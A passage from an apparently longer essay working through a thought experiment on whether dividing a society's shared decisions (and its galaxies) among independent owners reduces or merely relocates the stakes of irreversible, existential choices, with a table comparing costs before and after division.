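A hypothetical society has to settle 1,000 matters together. Of these, 990 are everyday ones such as landscape and schooling. A side overruled on one of them loses 1 unit, and the best compromise gives people 80% of what they wanted. The other ten include existential risk. A side overruled on one of these loses 100 units, the best compromise gives people 20% of what they wanted, and eight of the ten choices are irreversible.

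Division lets each holder settle everyday matters alone, but it also adds the question of who gets what. That question is as serious as the other ten, and the answer can't be undone.

| Measure | Before division | After division |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shared questions | 1,000 | 11 |
| Total cost to the losing sides | 1,990 | 1,100 |
| Average loss under the best compromise | about 21% | 80% |
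| Choices nobody can undo | 8 | 9 |

The number of questions falls by 99%, but the total stakes fall by only 45%. If having more independent owners doubled the stakes of the original ten questions, the total would rise to 2,100, above its level before the division. The average disagreement becomes much deeper because the easy questions are gone, although no single dispute has changed. Comparing how far apart people are on the same question before and after the division would be more informative.

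These measures are hard to apply to real cases. Earth's climate could count as one question or as separate questions about temperature, rainfall and sea level. The holders could estimate stakes by asking how much of their share people would give up to avoid being overruled, but people might exaggerate. Reversibility depends partly on time and money. A society can repeal a bad tax within a year and restore a forest in a few centuries, but it can never recall a fast probe.

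People could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the division succeeded. Those who think division shrinks the problem can point to the 989 fewer questions. Those who think it makes matters worse will care more about the stakes, especially whether independent owners raise them. The claim that division only moves the problem rests mainly on the founding choice, which is a single question no matter how many others disappear.

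People might also design the division differently. Merging a million shares into a thousand would leave fewer owners who could cause a catastrophe, but the people within each share would have more to argue about. A universal ban on dangerous experiments would lower the stakes, but if every probe carried an enforcer that nobody could update, a mistake in the ban would be permanent.

Better science could settle part of the dispute. If physicists showed that vacuum decay was impossible, and defence proved much easier than attack, independent owners would be far less dangerous to one another. Ana and Carl would still have to decide whether to divide the galaxies equally or by wealth, and who else should have a say.
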